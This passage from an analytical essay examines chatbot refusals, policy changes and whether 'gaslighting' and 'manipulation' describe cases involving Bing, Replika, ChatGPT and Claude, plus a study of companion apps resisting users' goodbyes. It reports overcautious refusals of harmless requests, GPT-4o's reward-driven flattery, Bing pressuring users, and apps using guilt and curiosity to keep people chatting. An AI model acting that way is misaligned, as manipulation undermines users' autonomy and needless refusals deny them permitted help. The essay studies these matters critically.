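On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, as OpenAI extended its age checks. The feature did not launch that month, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given up the plan. InsideHook, drawing on a report in Ars Technica, mentions employees reluctant to build the service and investors worried about its consequences, and suggests that the lawsuits also played a part. ChatGPT's users had only been promised the feature, unlike Replika's customers,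 who were already using the one they lost. But for people who had believed Altman's talk of treating adults like adults, the reversal was another reason to distrust the company.

Users can also mistake a change in the written rules for a new refusal. When OpenAI revised its usage policies at the end of October 2025, Mail.ru ran the headline *Open AI запретила ChatGPT давать консультации по праву и медицине* ("OpenAI has banned ChatGPT from giving legal and medical advice"). QuiFinanza explained that the chatbot would still answer such questions, but people were not to use it in place of a licensed professional. QuiFinanza considered the ban more legal than technical because it shifted responsibility to the user.

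On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced rules on violence that restrict what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and security systems. The rules also limit what it tells users of any age about the weapons used in past mass attacks, how the attackers obtained them and how much harm they did. If a user's recent conversations contain signs of possible violence, ChatGPT may also become more cautious about questions that look harmless, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026).

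*OpenAI înăsprește regulile ChatGPT pentru adolescenți* (Moise, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. Parents with linked accounts will be told if their teenager is suspended. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can verify their age.

Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had stressed that people talk about violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and that the company trained ChatGPT to recognise the difference. The new rules rely less on recognising it. A historian who compares how attackers obtained their guns may now get a vaguer answer whatever her reasons. OpenAI argues that such details could help someone plan an attack or add to an attacker's notoriety. The rules limit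 a type of information, not an opinion, but gun owners will run into that limit more often than most people. Some of them will probably see it as political, given the earlier claims of political bias after a gun shop's advertisement was refused.

The Polish magazine CHIP offered a more cynical explanation, that OpenAI was protecting itself against claims that its chatbot had told somebody something it shouldn't have, but the magazine still thought the changes were necessary and somewhat late. OpenAI could have had both motives, and it had concerns besides lawsuits. Engadget recalled that Altman had publicly apologised for not alerting the police to alarming chats connected with the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, earlier that year. According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

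### What the public wants, and whether refusals hurt support for safety

Surveys show that Americans broadly favour safety rules for AI. In a Gallup poll from 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Neither question was about refusals, and a person who supports strict rules in general can still be angry when ChatGPT won't discuss her medication.

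In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible replies to contested prompts, then compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported that they largely agreed with the Spec. But OpenAI designed the study and was evaluating its own rules, and overall agreement can hide sharp disagreement about particular subjects, such as sex or politics.

People also seem to favour more refusals as citizens than as users. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred a full answer even when their assigned motive was harmful, and visitors to Chatbot Arena usually voted against refusals. A company that relied on polls would refuse more often than a company that relied on votes for individual replies.

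A common argument is that annoying refusals reduce support for AI safety as a whole. The term "AI safety" covers everything from keeping pictures inoffensive to keeping powerful systems under human control, and most people encounter only the refusals. Someone who has seen a model refuse a question about a balanced diet on "safety" grounds might conclude that the whole field is fussy or political, and then oppose tests for dangerous capabilities too. This is plausible, and the executive order shows that politicians do use memorable refusals and distorted images to argue for new rules. But the order was about bias, and it did not touch limits on weapons and self-harm. The government's most direct move against refusals, GSA's draft, followed a dispute over military contracts.

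The claim that refusals lower public support for safety work so far lacks evidence. None of the experiments on refusals described earlier measured participants' views on regulation or safety research. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, refusals did not lower people's overall opinion of the system, but those refusals carried no moral judgement. A survey that found less support among frequently refused users would not show that refusals were the cause, because people who already dislike safety rules may test them more often and so be refused more.

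An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to an assistant that refuses harmless requests either often or rarely. After several weeks of use, the researchers would ask participants whether they support independent safety tests, limits on dangerous capabilities and funding for safety research. A third group could use an assistant that sometimes gives dangerous answers, because the lawsuits suggest that too few refusals can also damage trust.

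## Whether "gaslighting", "manipulation" and "abuse" fit

Some users accuse chatbots, or the companies that make them, of gaslighting, manipulation or abuse. These words normally describe how one person treats another, and often why. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed definitions that can be used to check whether the accusations fit the cases from 2023 to 2026.

### Gaslighting

The word "gaslighting" comes from *Gas Light*, a 1938 play that Hollywood later filmed. A husband tries to convince his wife that she can't trust her perception of the gas lights in their apartment, which dim when he goes out. Kirk-Giannini recounts in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* that the husband is secretly searching the apartment above for jewels, and his wife's self-doubt protects that secret.

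In a 2014 article excerpted in Philosophy News, the philosopher Kate Abramson defines gaslighting as a form of emotional manipulation. The gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that her perceptions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". In her book *On Gaslighting*, Abramson adds that the gaslighter also wants to make her actually unable to form sound beliefs. According to a review in the New York Journal of Books, Abramson distinguishes gaslighting from lying, dismissing and guilt-tripping, and holds that it is never a one-off. By that standard, a company that lies to its customers once about an update has not gaslit them.

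Sweet (2019), in *The Sociology of Gaslighting*, puts more weight on power. She interviewed women in domestic violence support groups and defines gaslighting as attempts to create a "surreal" environment by making the other person in an intimate relationship seem or feel crazy. She argues that anyone can try this, but it does serious damage only when the gaslighter can draw on inequalities between the two people. A man who calls his partner hysterical can rely on an old prejudice about women, which the police or a judge may share.

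On Kirk-Giannini's account, a speaker can gaslight a hearer without wishing to undermine her. The speaker deliberately tells her something that, if true, would give her good reason to doubt her competence to judge some kind of matter. The speaker doesn't know that the claim is true or that she is incompetent. Because she takes the speaker's word seriously, she then has to distrust either herself or the speaker.

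The closest precedent for complaints about AI companies comes from social media. Influencers on Instagram noticed that some of their posts suddenly reached hardly anyone beyond their followers, and called this shadowbanning. In 2018 Instagram told the news site TechCrunch that shadowbanning "is not a real thing". But the company filtered out posts that broke its rules and hid recent posts under certain hashtags. Cotter's *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, which draws on interviews with 17 influencers, calls this "black box gaslighting", meaning that a platform uses its authority over its own algorithms to undermine users' confidence in what they know about those algorithms.

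One influencer had tried with her colleagues to work out what triggered the drops, but after the denial she no longer thought shadowbanning was real. Others stopped trusting Instagram. Instagram may have meant something narrower by "shadowbanning" than the influencers did, in which case its denial would be literally true but still misleading.

Divon, Are and Briggs (2025) have since applied the idea more widely in *Platform gaslighting*, using 36 sets of interviews and six public statements by platforms. They describe gaslighting as a pervasive communication strategy at Meta and TikTok, found wherever the companies' messages directly contradicted users' experience, evidence and research. This is a very broad use of the word, because a platform can contradict a user's experience and be right. The dictionary definition quoted by Philosophy News is broader still and covers anyone who grossly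 misleads another person, especially for their own advantage. Users who mean only this don't have to prove much about anyone's motives.

### Manipulation and abuse

Many philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator steers someone's decision without her noticing how, often by exploiting a weakness, whereas an honest persuader gives reasons openly. This definition leaves out guilt trips, which can work even when the victim sees what is happening. On other accounts, manipulation therefore requires an intention to get around the person's judgement. Since it is unclear whether a language model has intentions, another approach is to examine incentives, meaning whether the model's training or the company's income rewards the behaviour.

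Which cases count as manipulation depends on the definition. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 fits the incentive account well, because OpenAI had begun to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), a guide to finding privacy risks in AI systems, also treats telling people what they want to hear as potentially manipulative, even if nobody intends it. By this standard, the warm GPT-4o was more manipulative than the cooler models that users complained about.

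Abuse is a pattern of behaviour. In the research that Sweet reviews, it includes humiliation, isolation and control over details of the victim's life, such as what she wears. The victim often depends on the abuser, and the harm builds up over time. A single frightening or insulting message can be part of abuse but isn't abuse by itself.

These definitions yield six questions to ask about a case:

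1. Did somebody conceal a change or its cause?
2. Did somebody deny what the user had correctly observed?
3. Did they know that the denial was false?
4. Did they want the user to doubt her own judgement, or make her doubt it?
5. Did they have much more power than she did?
6. Did she come to harm?

Gaslighting in Abramson's or Sweet's sense requires most of these. Manipulation doesn't need a denial, and abuse depends mainly on power and harm, kept up over time.

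### Five cases

The table leaves out unequal power because it was present in every case. Each company could change its product overnight, and users could only complain or leave.

| Case | Concealment by the company | False denial by the company | False statement by the model | Did the speaker know? | Self-doubt | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | In part | None known | Yes, in arguments with users | No sign of it | None reported | Mostly slight |
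| Replika, 2023 | Yes | Disputed | Possible | Unclear | Some | Serious for some |
| ChatGPT router, 2025 | In part | None known | Possible | The model often couldn't | Plausible | Not measured |
| GPT-4o retirement, 2026 | No | None known | None known | Does not apply | Little sign of it | Grief for some |
| Claude's reminders, 2025 | In part | None known | Possible | The model could see the reminder | Claude's replies invited it | Distress for some |

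None of the five cases meets every condition, usually because the company did not knowingly deny the change. Microsoft admitted restricting Bing, and OpenAI confirmed the router and announced GPT-4o's retirement in advance.

The models are harder to judge. Bing told a user to admit being wrong and apologise, which sounds like a gaslighter's demand. It also tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. But *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a literary study of chatbot transcripts, describes chatbots as machines "without communicative intent", though it also warns that they can manipulate users. Kirk-Giannini's account of gaslighting requires a speaker who communicates deliberately, so if the study is right, a model can't gaslight anyone in his sense, even when its words resemble gaslighting. Microsoft could have gaslighted users, but it had no evident reason to want Bing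 to argue with its customers, and it quickly restricted the behaviour.

A model can also deny something it has no record of, while its company has the full record. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* describes a hypothetical chatbot in a personnel department that tells an employee her holiday is approved and later denies having said so. The framework calls this "effectively 'gaslighting'" her. If the chatbot has no access to the first conversation, its denial is false but it isn't hiding anything. The employer, however, might have a log that shows what the chatbot said. "Gaslighting" would fit if a manager had read that log and still told her that she must have imagined the approval.

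The Replika case comes closest to meeting the criteria of concealment and harm. Luka gave subscribers no warning of its filter, and the chatbots' stock reply presented the filter as the companion's own wish. When Luka's chief executive denied having promised adult content, she contradicted what some customers remembered buying, which is the sort of denial Cotter describes. But she may have believed her own narrow reading of Luka's advertisements. The users who reassured each other that they weren't crazy seem to have worried more about how other people saw their grief than about Luka's statements.

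Replika's users also depended on a company, Luka, that controlled something they loved, which is some reason to use the word "abuse". But Luka controlled only the companion. It didn't cut anyone off from friends or money, and it restored the old companions to earlier customers within weeks. "Betrayal" or "broken promise" would describe the complaint better.

Claude's reminders raise the question of self-doubt most directly. Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, explains which contradictions give someone strong reason to doubt her own competence. A palaeontologist has little reason to doubt hers if someone tells her that her view about the extinction of the dinosaurs is implausible, because good palaeontologists can be wrong about such things. She has much stronger reason if someone tells her that the yellow vase in front of her is blue, because people with normal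 eyesight almost never make that mistake.

Most disputes about whether a model has got worse are like the dinosaur case. A competent programmer can misjudge whether Claude's code has got worse since last month, so telling her that it hasn't is ordinary disagreement. Telling her that she misread the model's name on a label she can plainly see would be closer to the vase case.

Claude suggested to Mary Vale that her attachment to its persona might be a delusion, which was more serious than either because it called into question her grip on reality. But Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from feeding delusions, the opposite of a gaslighter's aim. If manipulation means hidden influence, the most manipulative detail in the five cases is the reminder's instruction that Claude present critiques "as its own opinion", although that instruction may have had a harmless purpose.

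Anthropic's response to complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 fits "gaslighting" better than anything in the table. Its first replies implied that users were largely to blame. It later said that it never intentionally degrades its models, which denied only a narrow version of the complaint, much like Instagram's statement about shadowbanning. But there is no evidence that Anthropic wanted its customers to doubt themselves, and it published a detailed account of its mistakes within weeks. The early replies fit "black box gaslighting" reasonably well, but they don't meet Abramson's definition.

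### Effect without intent

The best defence of the users' words is that gaslighting can feel the same to the person experiencing it whether or not anyone intended it. Kirk-Giannini discusses a case from Abramson's article in which a graduate student tells her peers that she feels ignored because of her gender. They ask for examples and explain each one away as a misreading. Nothing in the story shows that they want to undermine her, and some may just enjoy arguing, but she still ends up doubting her judgement. Abramson also allows for gaslighters who don't know what they are doing, with the phrase "consciously or not".

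Some philosophers argue that gaslighting can be purely structural, with no individual behind it, and that it can make people doubt their decency as well as their sanity. An assistant could make a grieving daughter doubt her decency by lecturing her about privacy when she asks how to recover her mother's messages.

Requiring proof of intent is also impractical, because users can't inspect a company's motives. Such a definition would most protect the companies that best concealed theirs. Cotter makes a similar point about Instagram. Nobody outside the company could establish its intentions, so people who disputed its statement risked looking irrational.

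One objection to defining gaslighting only by its effects is that the definition doesn't distinguish a wrong from a mishap. When some of Anthropic's servers gave worse answers in August 2025, people whose replies came from working servers said online that Claude was fine. They may have made affected users doubt themselves, but they were honestly reporting what they saw. Calling this gaslighting would treat them like the husband in the play *Gas Light*. It would also obscure the right response, because a mishap calls for a repair and perhaps an apology, while deliberate deception may call for punishment.

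A company that has the logs but tells customers they are mistaken without checking is careless, which is worse than an innocent error but isn't lying. Many of the gaslighting accusations in the cases above are really accusations of carelessness. Saying that a company denied a problem without looking is less dramatic than saying it gaslit users, but users can often show that it is true.

Loose use of "gaslighting" may also hurt people who need the word for something worse. Sweet cites a 2014 survey of about 2,500 women who had called an American domestic violence hotline. Nearly three-quarters said that a partner had deliberately done things to make them feel they were going crazy. Just over half said that a partner had threatened to tell the authorities they were "crazy" to keep them from getting something they wanted or needed. For these women, getting help can depend on being believed.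 Sweet recounts a case in which a husband broke his wife's arm and told their friends that she had fallen over drunk. A judge who mostly hears "gaslighting" from people annoyed by a software update may take the word less seriously when a woman in her position uses it.

This harm is plausible, but none of this research measures it. The word had spread to politics and everyday quarrels long before anyone applied it to chatbots, so AI users can have diluted it only a little. Its popularity may have helped some people recognise what a partner was doing to them. Users can avoid most of the risk by describing the act itself, for example by saying that the company changed the model and told them it hadn't.

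### Two victims and two sets of remedies

Users who say "gaslighting" describe themselves as the victim, while those who say "lobotomized" or "silenced" describe the chatbot as the victim, so the two complaints need different remedies.

If users are the victims, consumer protection offers familiar remedies: notice of changes, honest answers about them, a way to appeal and sometimes a refund. Samuel Mayworm studied people who believed they had been shadowbanned. He advises platforms to explain why they suppress certain content and to validate users' experiences "instead of denying that they suppress content", according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*. An AI company could do the same by confirming a change as soon as users report it.

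Disclosure can also leave users feeling gaslit. Instagram later added Account Status, which shows people any restrictions on their accounts. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory* quotes a researcher who said that the tool and a paid support service made creators feel "scammed and gaslit" instead of better informed. A label such as "answered by another model" might have a similar effect if it gave no reason for the switch.

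If the model is the victim, a notice achieves nothing. The remedy would be to leave the model as it was, restore it or let it speak freely, as the people who wanted to save Sydney and GPT-4o demanded. It might also mean protecting models from users. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an interaction in which somebody blamed an AI agent more and more intensely and pushed it towards apparent helplessness. It finds "clear signs of gaslighting" directed at the agent, whereas the usual accusation is that the AI gaslights the user. But it also describes the pattern as simulated and an imitation of human behaviour, so it doesn't show that the agent suffered.

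Remedies for harm to users can conflict with remedies for harm to the model. Letting Claude end an abusive conversation may protect the model, if it has interests, but to the user it is another refusal. Restoring GPT-4o would please those who saw its removal as a killing, but could harm a user whom its flattery had made more dependent. A company that took both claims of harm seriously would still need to decide whether to put the user or the model first. The evidence for harm to users is much stronger, because researchers can check people's reports of distress against their behaviour.

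### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest documented case of chatbot manipulation involves companion apps' responses to users saying goodbye, and is unrelated to safety measures. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined these responses. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in three real-world datasets contained a farewell, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one. A farewell therefore gives the software a clear signal that an engaged customer is about to leave.

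The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people coded each app's reply to that message. Of the 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 37.4% used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used none. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

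Two experiments then tested the tactics. In the first, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one modelled on the apps' replies. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In the second, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

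| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
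| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The researchers' headline figure was an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half on average. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so participants weren't trying to get to bed or back to work. In another experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at something left unsaid worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship.

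Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished remark, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot that it mattered. Some participants discussed the study on Reddit afterwards, and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. The language of abusive relationships seems apt in a case like this, because someone who had lived through one recognised the tactic.

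These replies meet the definitions of manipulation better than the safety cases do. They come just after a person has said what she wants to do, and they use guilt, curiosity or pressure to change her mind. The five apps also earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases, so they can make more when people use them for longer. By contrast, refusals, crisis lines and Claude's advice to go to sleep tend to end or cool the conversation.

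De Freitas and colleagues infer that the design is deliberate from these incentives and from Flourish's different behaviour, but they have no internal documents to prove it. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce possessive lines without being designed to. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been possessive because users like them that way. A company that profits from the behaviour and could test for it is responsible for leaving it in place, whatever its origin.

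The second experiment suggests that customers won't always force a company to remove a reply they find manipulative. People rated the unfinished remark as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others or hold the company liable. The unfinished remark had also kept people in the chat longest.
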